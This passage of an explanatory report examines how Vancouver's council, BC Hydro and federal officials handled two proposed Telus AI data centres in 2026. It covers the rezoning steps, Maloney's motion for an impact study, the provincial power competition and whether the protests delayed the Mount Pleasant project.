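Council decides on a rezoning in two steps. It first approves the rezoning in principle, with conditions. Once the owner has met them, council enacts the by-law and the new zoning takes effect. City staff noted in their Mount Pleasant report that the first vote gives the applicant no legal rights and does not oblige council to enact the by-law. Council could therefore approve the data centre in principle and still stop it later.

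The owner then needs a development permit, which settles the design, and a building permit. Councillors do not normally vote on either. The city's planning director or the Development Permit Board, a panel of senior officials, decides on the development permit.

Even after a building opens, council can tighten the Noise Control By-law, and the city issues the licences that businesses need to operate. Vancouver had no special licence for data centres in the summer of 2026, and Maloney wanted staff to look into creating one.

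The two sites had reached different stages by June 2026.

| Approval | Who decides | Mount Pleasant | West Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning that allows a data centre | Council | Still needed | Already in place |
| Development permit | Planning director or Development Permit Board | Still needed | Unclear |
| Building permit | City staff | Still needed | Unclear |
| Business licence | City | Needed to operate | Needed to operate |

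The status of the permits for the West Georgia site is unclear because Telus's account conflicts with the one in Maloney's motion. Both could be right, because the city approved an office building there in 2020 and Westbank may have held an older permit that it needed to revise for the ten-storey data centre.

The marchers went to City Hall to oppose both buildings, but council had a decisive vote coming on only the smaller one.

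### Did "bulk data storage" hide an AI project?

The city defended its early description of the Mount Pleasant project as "bulk data storage", saying this was the standard zoning category. It also said that the rezoning process does not distinguish between kinds of data, according to Vancity Lookout's *In cities across Canada hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre proliferation* (2026).

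That doesn't really answer Guerric Haché of No AI Vancouver, who complained about electricity and cooling. On those subjects, the city said only that staff usually review the details later, for the development permit.

The application included a power figure of up to 40 MW, according to the City of Vancouver staff report. If Westbank supplied that number at the start, the city could have printed it on the sign outside the building. Residents would have known that this was not an ordinary storage business, even if the sign still used the official category.

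The staff report, finished seven weeks after the Telus announcement, does not mention artificial intelligence. Telus appears only in the standard instructions about utility connections, as an example of a company whose lines must run underground.

The city gave notice through a webpage published on 12 December 2025, a sign put up on 22 January and about 2,900 postcards mailed on 26 January. The two-week limit that one resident complained about applied only to a question-and-answer period, from 28 January to 10 February, which drew three submissions. The online comment form was available from December to May.

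Someone who read the webpage closely might also have learned what the building was for. In July, a person who works next door wrote to council that the applicant had said on that page that it would be an AI data centre. The letter, which is in the City of Vancouver's file of objections, does not include the date of the applicant's post, which could have been months before the Telus announcement or some time after it.

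The city followed its usual procedure and used a term that meant little to most residents. It probably did not mean to hide anything.

#### Leaving the details until later

A sensible reason to leave technical details for the permit stage is that designing a cooling system is expensive, and an owner may not want to pay for the design before knowing whether the city will allow the building. This order works well enough for most projects.

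This order works badly for a data centre, because people object mainly to the noise and the power use. It also leaves the decision about noise to city officials, because the applicant doesn't have to explain how loud the fans will be until after elected councillors have voted.

The city was also willing to change the order when it wanted something itself. Westbank must produce a waste heat study before the Mount Pleasant rezoning can take effect, covering its cooling concept and how heavily it expects to use the computers. Staff could have asked for a noise study at the same stage, and much of the engineering work would have been useful for both.

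### The staff report of 30 June

The planning department recommended approval in principle because it considered the data centre an industrial use on industrial land. Vancouver's by-law classifies bulk data storage as "transportation and storage", so the project fit the city's official development plan even though the site's zoning did not allow it.

The City of Vancouver report is less convincing about the Broadway Plan, the more detailed plan for that part of the city. Staff wrote that the plan had not anticipated rezonings of single properties in this area, but that the project was "broadly consistent" with it. They added that the plan is meant to build up the area's cluster of digital media, biomedical and high-tech workplaces, and that a data centre suited the businesses choosing to locate there. But a floor of servers normally employs far fewer people than a floor of offices, and the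 report's "Employment Lands Analysis" section does not estimate how many people would work in the building.

#### A hearing that the law did not require

Staff recommended a public hearing, although the Vancouver Charter, the provincial law that gives the city its powers, did not require one. They also told councillors that council could skip the hearing and decide at an ordinary meeting, because the shape of the building would not change.

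The 579 submissions consisted of 289 comment forms, three questions and 287 phone calls, emails and other messages. Of the comment forms, 275 (95 per cent) were opposed, three were in favour and 11 were mixed. However, people who object to a project are usually more likely to fill in a form. The report gives no such breakdown for the calls and emails, so the 95 per cent figure applies only to the comment forms.

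Many respondents had feared that there would be no hearing. This is the clearest case of public pressure changing what staff recommended before the July votes. (Council later put the hearing off until after the election.)

#### The missing floor plans

Westbank did not give staff detailed floor plans. Planners measure density by the floor space ratio, which is a building's floor area divided by the area of its site. Westbank asked for a ratio of 3.0, or about 8,300 square metres of floor area on a 2,767-square-metre site. Staff thought the project would need a ratio of as much as 4.2, or about 11,600 square metres.

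The building would not get bigger. The extra area is mostly the underground parking, which would count towards the ratio once it held servers.

Staff said they would support 4.2, but Westbank kept 3.0 in the draft by-law and would have to ask council for an amendment if the final design needed more. Westbank may have planned to use less of the basement than staff assumed, or it may not have finished the design. Either way, staff were recommending approval of a data centre without knowing its floor area to within 3,300 square metres.

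#### No levy

The city expected to receive no development cost levies, which help pay for public works as a city grows, and no cash contribution towards community amenities. The charges apply to additional floor area, and by Westbank's figures there was none. If Westbank later asked for the higher ratio, the city could charge for the difference.

So the city would mainly get the waste heat. Other conditions cover the café's patio and planters and require new street trees to be at least six centimetres thick. None of the conditions sets a noise limit for the data centre.

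#### How staff answered the public

An appendix to the report groups the objections by subject and gives short replies to most of them.

| Objection | Staff's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| There might be no public hearing | Staff recommended one | Council could still decide not to hold one |
| Strain on the grid and higher power bills | BC Hydro oversees supply and prices, and has policies for new data centres | Who would pay for local upgrades |
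| Water use and climate | The building by-law covers recirculating cooling water | How much water the building would use, and its emissions |
| Controversial customers | The city has no policy on local businesses that serve "contentious clients" | Whether it should have one |
| Wrong location | It is an industrial use in an industrial area | The effect on the nearest homes |
| Housing would be better | City policy does not support housing on protected industrial land | Very little |
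| Constant noise | The noise by-law regulates industrial sites | Whether the building could comply |
| Less parking | The owner must meet the parking by-law at the permit stage | How many spaces would be lost |
| Harm to local character | None | Everything |
| Few jobs and little economic benefit | None | Everything |

The city's reply about housing is the strongest, because refusing the data centre would not have produced any homes. Its reply about power is also reasonable, since the city does not run the electricity system. The city did not reply about jobs, which is harder to excuse because it protects this kind of land for employment.

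### Orr and Sim

Sean Orr, COPE's only councillor at the time, went to both marches. At the first, he told CTV News he had received many emails about the data centres and was trying to learn as much as he could, CP24 reported. He also acknowledged that the Vancouver buildings differed from the very large ones in the United States.

By the march of 27 June he had a longer list of questions, which he sent to Vancity Lookout by email:

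- Would the data centres really create jobs?
- Would the data really be sovereign?
- Were the buildings safe, and were they the best use of scarce land?
- Who would pay for upgrades to the grid?
- How much heat and noise would they produce?
- Would the equipment soon be out of date, as newer chips replaced it?

The last question is a good one, but the marchers seldom raised it. Telus would have borne most of the cost of obsolete chips, but the neighbourhood could still have ended up with an expensive building that was hard to use for anything else.

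Orr called residents' concerns "very visceral" but was still cautious. He overstated one of these concerns when he said the region was running out of drinking water, since its reservoirs were at typical levels in June.

His position became firmer in July, when he seconded Maloney's motion. He told The Martlet that his biggest concern was the lack of rules for assessing such projects. That view was close to Maloney's, and his public statements were milder than his party's call for a moratorium.

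Mayor Ken Sim had spoken at the launch of the data centres in May, and some protesters chanted for his removal. His vote against Maloney's motion is better evidence of his position than that speech, because it shows he opposed adding this study to the process. He has also promoted the technology industry for years. Council unanimously approved his motion to expand Vancouver's "tech hubs" in February 2023, and he later tried unsuccessfully to put some of the city's reserves into Bitcoin.

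Sim took no part in the 21 July vote to postpone the public hearing because he was on leave, according to the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026).

### Maloney's motion, clause by clause

Before the vote, Maloney, OneCity's only councillor, argued that regulations had not caught up with large AI data centres (Daily Hive, *Lucy Maloney wants to press pause on Vancouver's AI data centres*, 2026). In the preamble to her motion, she pointed out that the two Telus buildings were not the only ones to consider, because an owner was already converting 175 West Cordova Street, downtown, under a 2022 permit application.

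The Maloney motion has seven clauses. The first six are instructions to staff, and the seventh says which of the reports must come before the Mount Pleasant rezoning.

| Clause | What staff would report on | Before the Mount Pleasant rezoning? |
|---|---|---|
| A | How to make applicants commission an independent assessment of water, greenhouse gases, air pollution, noise, heat and jobs | Yes |
| B | How to check data centre applications against the city's climate targets and other goals | No |
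| C | Noise complaints and other effects at existing data centres, including 175 West Cordova | No |
| D | Whether the noise by-law deals properly with continuous and low-frequency noise | No |
| E | How to enforce applicants' promises, for example with a special business licence and yearly disclosure of water use, power use and noise | Yes |
| F | How to get public benefits from data centres, such as larger payments when council rezones land | Yes |
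| G | Sets the deadlines for A, E and F | – |

Clause F would have addressed the zero figure in the staff report. Under the existing rules, an owner who turns offices into a data centre may pay nothing, even if the building becomes much more valuable, because the floor area stays the same. Maloney wanted staff to find ways for the city to share in that gain.

The clause D report should have been among those due before the rezoning. A low hum can be very annoying at night even when the overall sound level is modest, so it was important to know whether the by-law covered it. The assessment in clause A would have included noise, but it could only have shown whether a building met the existing limit, not whether that limit was adequate.

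Maloney's concern in the preamble was with "hyperscale" data centres, which the motion describes as designed for AI but does not define by size. A Council of Canadians toolkit puts the threshold at 50 MW, which would make West Georgia hyperscale but not Mount Pleasant. Yet the motion was stricter about Mount Pleasant, where council had more authority.

#### Was it a pause?

Daily Hive described the motion as a pause on considering large new data centres. *Telus AI Data Centres Could Stall If One Vancouver Councillor Gets Her Way* (2026), from iPhone in Canada, used stronger language, saying the motion would "freeze" the Mount Pleasant rezoning and "halt" permits for the downtown site.

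"Freeze" is a fair description for Mount Pleasant, because council could not have scheduled a decision until staff had reported on clauses A, E and F and confirmed that the project complied with the new rules. For West Georgia, staff would only have reported on options for securing compliance before the permit was issued. That report would not have stopped anyone from issuing the permit, so "halt" is wrong there.

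The motion was much narrower than the moratorium COPE wanted. It did not stop the city from accepting applications, and its deadlines covered only the two Telus buildings. Council could still have approved both buildings after receiving the reports.

However, clause A called only for a report on *how to develop* a requirement, while clause G depended on the requirement existing in time for Westbank to comply with it. Staff might have needed months to write the rules, and council would then have had to adopt them. Maloney set no date for any of this, so the freeze could have lasted much longer than "urgently" suggested.

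### The vote on 15 July

The committee that considered the motion consists of the whole council. Its minutes, the City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026), record that 21 members of the public spoke, all in support. Sim and councillors Lisa Dominato, Sarah Kirby-Yung, Mike Klassen, Peter Meiszner, Brian Montague and Lenny Zhou still voted the motion down. Pete Fry was absent, so the three votes in favour must have come from Maloney, Orr and Rebecca Bligh.

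The 21 speakers show that the motion had committed supporters, but they are no more representative of the city than the letters to council. Their number is little evidence of public opinion, though councillors had good reason to listen to their arguments.

#### Why did the majority vote no?

The minutes list the votes but not the arguments. The main news story on the vote is Dellplain's *A Tale of Two Cities*, written for Vancity Lookout and later reprinted by the Asian Pacific Post. It attributes the defeat to the majority party, ABC, and quotes Maloney at length, but does not quote any of the councillors who voted no.

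Timing may have been one reason. The City of Vancouver had already prepared its summary for a public hearing on Mount Pleasant on 23 July, eight days later, and passing clause G would have meant at least postponing that hearing. Some councillors may also have agreed with planning staff that BC Hydro, the building by-law and the noise by-law already dealt with the main concerns.

The problem with the timing explanation is that the majority could have deleted clause G and kept the rest of the motion. That same day, councillors sent Maloney's proposal for temporary shade structures and Orr's waterfront planning motion to staff, with an update on Orr's motion due in early 2027. Klassen replaced the text of her childcare motion with a weaker version. The minutes show no attempt to amend the data centre motion or refer it to staff.

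This suggests that the seven did not want the study even at a later date, though they may have voted the same way for different reasons.

### Klassen's innovation hub

Earlier that day, the same committee passed a motion by Klassen, an ABC councillor, to look into a technology innovation hub for Vancouver. The hub would be a building where start-ups, investors and researchers work near one another. Klassen's examples included Station F in Paris, Newlab in New York and Platform Calgary.

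Under the motion, staff are to study possible locations, funding and ways of running a hub, and report back by the middle of 2027. The motion did not commit the city to build anything. One possible source of money is a $400-million provincial fund for projects with the federal government. Klassen cited Ottawa's AI strategy as an opportunity for Vancouver, but his motion does not mention data centres.

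One member of the public spoke for the motion and one against. It passed 5–2, with Maloney and Orr opposed and four members absent, including Sim. Because the meeting ran until its 10 p.m. limit, the committee's recommendations went to council for approval on 28 July, according to the minutes (City of Vancouver, 2026). The City of Vancouver's *Roundup of Business at City Council for the week of July 13* (2026) instead says that council approved them on the night of the meeting.

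Maloney told Dellplain that she voted no because the technology industry already has plenty of money while the city has a tight budget, and because the motion read to her like a business case without enough public benefit. She also said that a city government should be neither "unquestioning cheerleaders" for AI nor "immovable naysayers".

Dellplain presents the two motions as evidence of a divided council. The votes support that, because all five councillors who backed the hub opposed Maloney's motion. But the two proposals were compatible, since a city can invite AI companies to share a building and still ask how loud a data centre will be. Clear rules might even help the industry, because a company could find out what it had to prove before it bought a site.

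### The second attempt, in November

Maloney brought the idea back after the election, and on 18 November the new council passed it unanimously. Jäger (2026) reports in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks' of AI data centres* that the assessment would cover the same subjects as in July: water, emissions, air pollution, noise, heat and jobs. Applicants would have to commission it before any rezoning or permitting could begin.

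The new wording fixed one of the problems with the July version, in which Maloney had asked only for a report on how to develop the requirement. This time, council told staff to "urgently develop" it.

Solomon Yi-Kieran, by then a councillor, added an amendment about the old dispute over names that asks staff to define AI data centres separately from other bulk data storage. That would make future notices much clearer, but the definition will be hard to write because the same building can run AI models one year and ordinary business software the next, and the city would struggle to check. A threshold in megawatts, like the one Seattle adopted in June, would be easier to enforce and closer to what the neighbours are worried about.

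Kris Krüg, who runs the BC + AI Ecosystem Association, suggested two tests to council: whether the harm is acceptable and whether the public shares in the returns. The assessment deals mostly with the first test. The second would need something like clause F from July, because a study of noise and water does not raise money for the city.

By late November, another round of public consultation on Mount Pleasant was approaching and the city hoped to have guidelines for bulk data storage, according to Dellplain (2026), in *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns of Vancouver’s looming AI data centres*. Westbank had already applied when council voted, so staff will have to decide whether a requirement that applies "before any rezoning" covers its application. The new rule can affect the West Georgia building only if it still needs a permit.

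## How did the provincial and federal governments respond?

Neither government paused the Vancouver projects after the marches. British Columbia kept a system for rationing electricity to data centres that it had launched in January 2026, before Telus announced its plan. More than half of the power for the Telus sites was exempt from this system. The federal government continued to promote new data centres, though in September it published principles for them that covered some of the marchers' concerns.

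### How British Columbia rations power

BC Hydro normally has to supply any customer who meets its conditions, on a first-come, first-served basis. The province made an exception in November 2025 by passing the Energy Statutes Amendment Act (Bill 31). According to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026), the law allows special rules for customers who store and process data, including for AI, and for those who make hydrogen for export.

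Part of the province's reasoning, according to its framework page, was that these sectors offer "limited socio-economic and/or environmental benefits" compared with using the same electricity for mining, oil and gas or liquefied natural gas (LNG). Many marchers would agree that the benefits are limited, but would disagree about where the power should go instead. Chuck Wright, who marched in June, was as unhappy about LNG as about data centres.

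Before writing the detailed rules, the energy ministry met with 29 First Nations, 34 local governments and 33 industry stakeholders. It then lowered its proposed price premium for successful data centres and reduced the electricity cuts they would have to make when the grid needed it.

#### What was on offer

The competition opened on 1 February 2026. BC Hydro (2026) offered up to 300 MW to AI data centres and up to 100 MW to conventional ones over two years. Any unused conventional share will go to AI. BC Hydro has reserved another 200 MW for hydrogen exporters in a later round. If data centres used the full 400 MW all year, they would use about 3,500 GWh, more than a third of the extra 9,700 GWh a year that BC Hydro thinks the province could need by 2035.

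Projects below 10 MW don't have to compete. *Welcome or Not?* (Watson, 2026) describes two projects below this threshold, Bell's AI data centres in Kamloops (7 MW) and Merritt (6.5 MW). A developer can't avoid the competition by splitting a larger project into small phases, because BC Hydro counts the phases together.

BC Hydro can also supply each site with at most 145 MW through the current round. That is less than half of what Skeena Data Centers would need for the 300 MW campus it has floated in Terrace, in northern British Columbia. Skeena's founder, Christopher Chong, told Watson that the campus could run on renewable power but might also connect to a planned gas pipeline. Limiting grid power could therefore lead some developers to burn gas instead, which would be worse for the climate.

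#### How BC Hydro picks the winners

BC Hydro planned the competition in five steps:

1. By 9 March, applicants filed their bids with security of $25,000 per megawatt. They had to accept a price at least 10 per cent above the standard rate and agree to cut their use on request.
2. BC Hydro rejected bids that did not meet the minimum terms or lacked financial backing.
3. It studied what connecting each remaining project would involve, with results due on 11 August.
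4. Applicants had until 25 August to improve their price or offer larger cuts in use.
5. BC Hydro scored the bids, ranked AI and conventional projects separately, and worked down each list until it had allocated the power.

The scoring gives the most weight to money and sovereignty.

| Criterion | Weight | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits to BC Hydro | 30% | Cost of supply, revenue, willingness to cut use |
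| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the applicant is incorporated, foreign control and access, share of the site set aside for sovereign use |
| Community and provincial economy | 20% | Jobs, training, reuse of industrial land, location in a region that has lost industry |
| Environment | 10% | Readiness to reuse heat, energy efficiency, water efficiency |
| First Nations | 10% | Ownership opportunities, jobs, contracts, letters of support |

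Water, heat and energy efficiency together count for only 10 per cent of the score, although they were among the most common concerns at the marches. A bidder with an excellent sovereignty score and a poor environmental one would usually beat a bidder with the opposite scores. Letters of support from First Nations count towards the score, but the criteria don't include noise or give explicit weight to the views of neighbours.

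The sovereignty criterion could affect the Vancouver sites. Telus, a Canadian company, would probably have scored well on it, but if Westbank's new partner is foreign, a bid for more power would start at a disadvantage.

#### The results

BC Hydro was due to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September, according to its *Emerging industries connections*. By early December it did not seem to have published any results. The competition rules allow it to name the applicants and winners and to describe where their projects are, but it has promised to keep individual bid prices private. Without the list of winners, residents elsewhere in the province may not know that a large data centre near them has been selected.

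According to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a successful project is not guaranteed power because it must still go through the usual connection process, where engineers work out what the grid can supply.

### Did the Telus sites have to compete?

They did not have to compete for the first 85 MW because the province exempted projects that were already well advanced, BC Hydro told Phan Nay. They would have to compete for the other 65 MW or so.

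To qualify for the exemption by the 1 February cut-off, a project connecting to the high-voltage transmission network needed a signed facilities study agreement, which commits the customer to detailed engineering work. A project connecting to the local distribution network needed to have paid a design deposit. The Telus sites must therefore have reached one of these stages more than three months before the public announcement.

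In a January news release from the Government of British Columbia (2026), jobs minister Ravi Kahlon defended the exemption as a way of "supporting projects already well underway". This is partly reasonable, because companies spend money on the assumption that the rules won't change halfway through, but the exemption weakened the province's main safeguard. Rachel Kitchin, a campaigner at the environmental group Stand.earth, told Canada's National Observer (republished by iNFOnews.ca) that the cap on power could be useful if it made companies show why their projects deserved electricity ahead of other needs. Telus never had to show this in the competition for its first 85 MW.

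It isn't clear whether anyone applied for the remaining 65 MW. BC Hydro won't identify applicants, and it declined to comment when a participant asked how it would treat Telus and Bell. If nobody applied by 9 March, the next chance should come in early 2028. The West Georgia building was due to open in early 2029 and could start with the power already secured, so the wait would not necessarily delay its opening, but it could limit how quickly the building expands.

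Westbank's new partner might be able to keep the exemption, because the province says it applies to projects at a certain stage. But this may depend on whether Telus or Westbank signed the agreements with BC Hydro, which neither company has published.

### What did the province say about the protests?

News reports on the June march include no direct reply from the premier or from Adrian Dix, the energy minister. Phan Nay's July article on the movement and Watson's article on data centres across the province quote neither of them. The premier or Dix may have commented elsewhere.

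Dix talked about data centres in January, when he launched the competition. He promised to manage demand by "directing power to projects that deliver the greatest long-term benefits", and said the process would also help AI companies get electricity quickly. He said this almost four months before the first march, so it is evidence of his general policy but not of what he thought about the protests.

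BC Hydro came closer to responding. Two days after the May march, Daily Hive quoted the utility as saying that it and the province were taking a "managed and phased approach to serving these large new loads" to keep electricity affordable and reliable for households. This fairly describes the policy for new data centres. It is less reassuring about the Telus sites, because their first 85 MW was outside the competition, which is the main means of managing these loads. The statement also didn't address noise or heat, which are not BC Hydro's responsibility.

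The province had a reason to avoid sounding hostile to the AI industry, because its economic strategy, Look West, names AI as a priority sector and aims to double technology employment to 400,000 jobs within ten years. Watson calls the resulting policy "metered" because the province welcomes the industry but limits its electricity. Technology companies have criticised the limits, and the marchers wanted much stricter ones.

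*Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026) describes how Ontario, Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia each set their own rules on grid access, power costs and local approvals. Ontario's "playbook", introduced that summer, favours companies that pay the full cost of their electricity and limit the harm to communities, the Asian Pacific Post reported. Alberta has removed many environmental and regulatory constraints to attract the industry, according to Watson. Strict rules in British Columbia could therefore push some projects, and their emissions, to Alberta.

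### Emily Lowan's call for a moratorium

Emily Lowan, the BC Green leader, called on the province to stop all new AI data centre development until people better understood its economic, health and environmental effects. Fishman traces this demand to a media release in May, while Watson puts it in late June, around the national day of protest, so Lowan may have made it more than once.

Lowan also accused the government of a "build-first, regulate-later" approach. The accusation is only partly fair on electricity, because the province had passed a law and set a limit on power before the Telus announcement, though it then exempted much of the Telus plan. The accusation is stronger on noise, heat and water, because the city planned to leave many details until after the Mount Pleasant rezoning vote.

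The province had the power to impose a moratorium. Phan Nay explains that the new legislation lets it stop public utilities from supplying data centres at all. It could have used this power to halt new connections across British Columbia without waiting for each council to change its zoning. Stopping the Telus sites would have been harder, because the government would have had to break its promise to well-advanced projects.

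Neither Phan Nay nor Watson reports a government answer to Lowan. In practice, the province kept the competition going.

#### Pressure from other towns

Local councils also asked for help with rules. In late May, councillors in Kamloops told staff to examine whether AI data centres should face different rules on tax, electricity and water. The council later voted to ask the Federation of Canadian Municipalities, which represents local governments, to press Ottawa for national standards. Councillor Katie Neustaeter told Watson that if the city waited for someone else to write a framework, "the train will have left the station". Another councillor, Dale Bass, supported a moratorium.

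Terrace began writing its own rules before it had received any data centre applications. On 22 June its council voted unanimously to consider separating data centres from other industrial uses in its zoning. Staff are drafting a definition based on size, water use and location, and residents would have a chance to comment on any by-law change. Vancouver's council did not ask for a separate definition of AI data centres until November.

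Merritt shows why the province would be reluctant to stop every data centre. Its mayor, Michael Goetz, hopes Bell's data centre will help replace tax revenue lost as logging and mining declined. The city will tax the building at five times the residential rate. But Bell expects to employ only 25 people there once it opens, and even Goetz wants no more than one or two such centres until the city knows more about their effects.

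### What does Ottawa want to build?

The federal AI strategy of 2026 includes a $500-million fund to invest in Canadian AI companies. Separately, it commits the government to supporting the construction of data centres with a combined capacity of at least 850 MW by 2030, Phan Nay reports.

Telus's original plan, at 151 MW, would have been equal to about 18 per cent of the 850 MW target, with the Vancouver buildings alone equal to 15 per cent. Not all of this capacity would have counted by 2030, because Telus did not expect to reach full size until 2032. Losing the Vancouver buildings would be inconvenient for Ottawa, but it could still meet the target without them. Bell's proposed data centre near Regina is about twice as large as the whole Telus cluster.

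The federal innovation department told The Tyee that it had also committed $925.6 million to large-scale sovereign AI infrastructure, and the government has allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal investor, to invest in data centres and their energy systems. Tech Newsday's *Canada backs major TELUS AI data centre expansion in BC* instead gives a figure of $2 billion over five years from 2024–25. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. None of them was a commitment to Telus.

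#### The case for computing in Canada

Researchers have made some of the better arguments for Ottawa's policy. Rahul Krishnan, who develops machine learning tools for health care at the University of Toronto, told Canada's National Observer that strict privacy rules make it hard to move health data across borders. With enough computing power in Canada, researchers could train and test AI on that data without relying on American companies.

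Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, agreed that depending on the United States had become risky. But he wanted Ottawa to be clear about who would use the data centres and warned about American companies "maple-washed" as Canadian.

Krishnan's argument supports building data centres somewhere in Canada, but it doesn't show that one has to be in Mount Pleasant. Telus chose Vancouver partly for its technology workforce, start-ups and undersea cable links to Asia. It also argued that some AI tools need computers nearby to respond very quickly. These are commercial advantages, and a councillor could reasonably give them less weight than the national need for computing.

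### What did federal politicians say about the opposition?

Taleeb Noormohamed, the AI minister's parliamentary secretary, told The Tyee in June that "data centres are getting built." It is unclear from Phan Nay's July article whether he said this before or after the march on 27 June. Noormohamed did not respond to Phan Nay's interview request for that article.

The statement is well founded as a prediction about Canada, since Bell and others are already building data centres. It was premature for Vancouver, because council had not voted on the Mount Pleasant rezoning and Ottawa has no vote on it.

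Noormohamed also said the Vancouver projects were being held to a high environmental standard. The design was probably better than average, at least on water. But Ottawa had no final agreement with Telus, so it had no agreed funding conditions to enforce. The strongest requirements came from the city, which wanted the waste heat, and those were still in draft.

#### Evan Solomon

At the project's launch, before the march, AI minister Evan Solomon said that "building is risk" and that the government would accept some of it but had to act "boldly and responsibly", Tech Newsday reported. He was talking about financial risk. Milind Kandlikar, a public policy professor at the University of British Columbia, told Canada's National Observer that this risk was real because AI data centres could become "stranded assets" if technology or demand changed faster than expected. Neighbours were worried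 about other risks, such as noise, which they would bear whether or not the investment paid off.

His office came closer to responding to the opposition in its answers to Phan Nay, published two days after the first march. The office called AI computing "core national infrastructure" and argued that Canadians should control where their sensitive data is stored and who can see it. It also said federal support "would need to be tied to clear public value".

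The office listed its criteria for projects: sovereignty, computing capacity, help for Canadian companies and researchers, economic benefits, Indigenous participation, a credible energy plan, a realistic timeline and value for Canada. The list did not include water, noise or the views of neighbours, so a project could do well on every criterion and still be unpopular with people living nearby. Kris Krüg, who supports building more computing capacity, complained to Phan Nay in July that Ottawa had not explained clearly what communities would gain.

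#### What did Canadians think?

A national poll in the summer of 2026 found that a majority of Canadians opposed government support for data centre construction, the Asian Pacific Post reported. The newspaper's one-sentence summary omits the pollster, the question, the sample size and the percentages, so it is weak evidence of how strong the opposition was. The question's wording could matter a lot, because "support" might mean grants, loans or a minister appearing at a launch.

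Even a large majority against government support would not show that most Canadians wanted to ban data centres, because some people may be happy for Telus to build one with its own money. The result is more awkward for Ottawa than for Westbank, because Ottawa has promised in its federal strategy the kind of help that respondents apparently opposed.

### The federal principles of September

On 3 September, Kervin (2026) reported in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development* that the federal government had published new principles for the industry. Under these principles, data centres should protect electricity customers from higher costs, limit water use, show local benefits and add strategic value.

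This was the clearest change in the federal position after the marches. The list that Solomon's office gave in May did not include water and local benefits as separate items. The protests may have contributed to the change, as may council votes in Kamloops and elsewhere or the provinces' new rules.

The principles could affect a project most directly if Ottawa makes them conditions of funding. It is unclear whether the Vancouver buildings would still seek that funding. Telus has kept only the Kamloops site, which even at the 25 MW planned in May would be far below the 100 MW that the federal programme originally required. The two Vancouver buildings together would still meet that threshold, but they have no publicly named operator.

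## Did the protests delay the data centres?

Public opposition helped delay the decision on the Mount Pleasant data centre from July 2026 until after the October election, though an overcrowded council calendar probably mattered as much. The delay did not cancel the project or affect the larger West Georgia building, which already had the zoning it needed.

### The votes of 14 and 21 July

On 14 July a staff report recommending approval of the Mount Pleasant rezoning came before council. Councillor Lucy Maloney moved to send it to the next day's committee meeting, where her motion for an independent study was on the agenda. Seven members voted that down, and the same seven rejected her study motion a day later.

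ABC councillor Lisa Dominato then moved to send the application to a public hearing, which the city had planned for 23 July. Her motion passed, with Pete Fry and Sean Orr opposed and Maloney abstaining, according to the City of Vancouver minutes. Orr had marched against the data centres. The minutes don't give his reasons for opposing the hearing, but it was only nine days away and staff had already recommended approval, so he may have wanted to slow the project down.

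Later that day, council rearranged its calendar for the rest of July, setting aside extra time on a Friday evening, a Saturday and the following Monday, and cancelling a committee meeting on 29 July. Brian Montague, also of ABC, proposed the cancellation because of the "extraordinarily high number of agenda items". In his amendment, he acknowledged that the scheduled meetings fell far short of the time council needed, so councillors knew about the overload on the day they sent the data centre to a hearing.

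On 21 July, Dominato introduced an urgent motion to reschedule the hearing. Councillors concluded that they first had to undo the 14 July vote, Daily Hive reported. Dominato then tried to withdraw the request to reconsider that vote, but five councillors, including Orr, blocked the withdrawal. Council agreed unanimously to reconsider. Montague moved to return the application to staff for more public consultation, Orr seconded the motion, and it passed unanimously. Mayor Ken Sim was on leave.

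Montague's motion cited the unusually high public interest and the amount of business council already had scheduled. It did not set a new date or mention the election. But council was about to break until the fall, so the decision effectively passed to whoever won in October.

### Was it protest or good timing?

COPE had been preparing its members to speak against the data centre at the hearing. Its council candidate, Solomon Yi-Kieran, told Phan Nay that the party was taking the delay "as a win" and credited public pressure. Yi-Kieran told Fishman that the delay "shows that turning out works".

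Orr, from the same party, was less sure. He agreed that the public had succeeded in delaying the hearing, but told Fishman that "it really came down to fortunate timing". Council had not met during the World Cup, so unusually many applications were waiting for hearings in July, several with long lists of speakers. He said council sent the data centre back to staff so that council could finish its other work by August. Montague similarly told Phan Nay that the move gave council time for its business.

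The two explanations are compatible because the speakers contributed to the overload. The hearing on 23 July went ahead without the data centre, and council began with a proposal for three downtown towers, the tallest up to 315 metres high. Fifty people spoke about the towers, 41 of them against, according to the City of Vancouver's *Public Hearing Minutes* (2026). The last speaker finished at 12:49 a.m., nearly seven hours after the meeting started, and council had to continue the following Monday.

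The tower proposal had drawn 164 letters of opposition by the time the speakers' list closed, while the data centre drew 174 from 14 to 20 July alone. If opponents of the data centre had been as likely to speak as opponents of the towers, about 44 would have turned up. The estimate is rough because some people who write letters would never speak at a meeting, but it suggests that council would have needed at least one more long evening.

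The World Cup backlog does not fully explain the delay, since councillors already knew about the backlog on 14 July. The main change over the next week was the public response. The letters arrived, 21 people spoke in favour of Maloney's motion, and COPE organised for the hearing. Councillors may also have taken a week to accept how far behind they were.

Opposition alone was not enough to delay a proposal either. Council heard the tower proposal despite the long list of opponents, and approved it on 27 July. In a less busy month, it could have heard the data centre application too, and the majority that had rejected Maloney's study might well have approved the rezoning.

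On 14 July, after both marches, council still chose an early hearing. People who wrote to council or were preparing to speak put more direct pressure on it. The marches probably prompted some of them, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

#### A postponed hearing

When Fishman's article appeared in August, council had not rejected the rezoning, and the application was still with city staff. The article's subheading, which says that the community had mobilised "to successfully resist the new builds", was premature. Even a refusal of the rezoning would have stopped only the smaller of the two buildings.

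Yi-Kieran said more cautiously that the delay at least gave the community more time to fight the project. The delay also meant that a different council would decide, which turned out to matter more than the extra months.

### The campaign after the June march

No AI Vancouver spent the rest of the summer turning a protest about two buildings into an election issue.

COPE was already campaigning at the Russian Hall meeting on 8 July, with posters for its mayoral candidate, Stephanie Allen. Phan Nay reported that some people there lived near the planned data centres, while others were worried about AI in their jobs and schools. The party also ran its own town halls, where it taught people how to organise.

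#### The rally of 26 July

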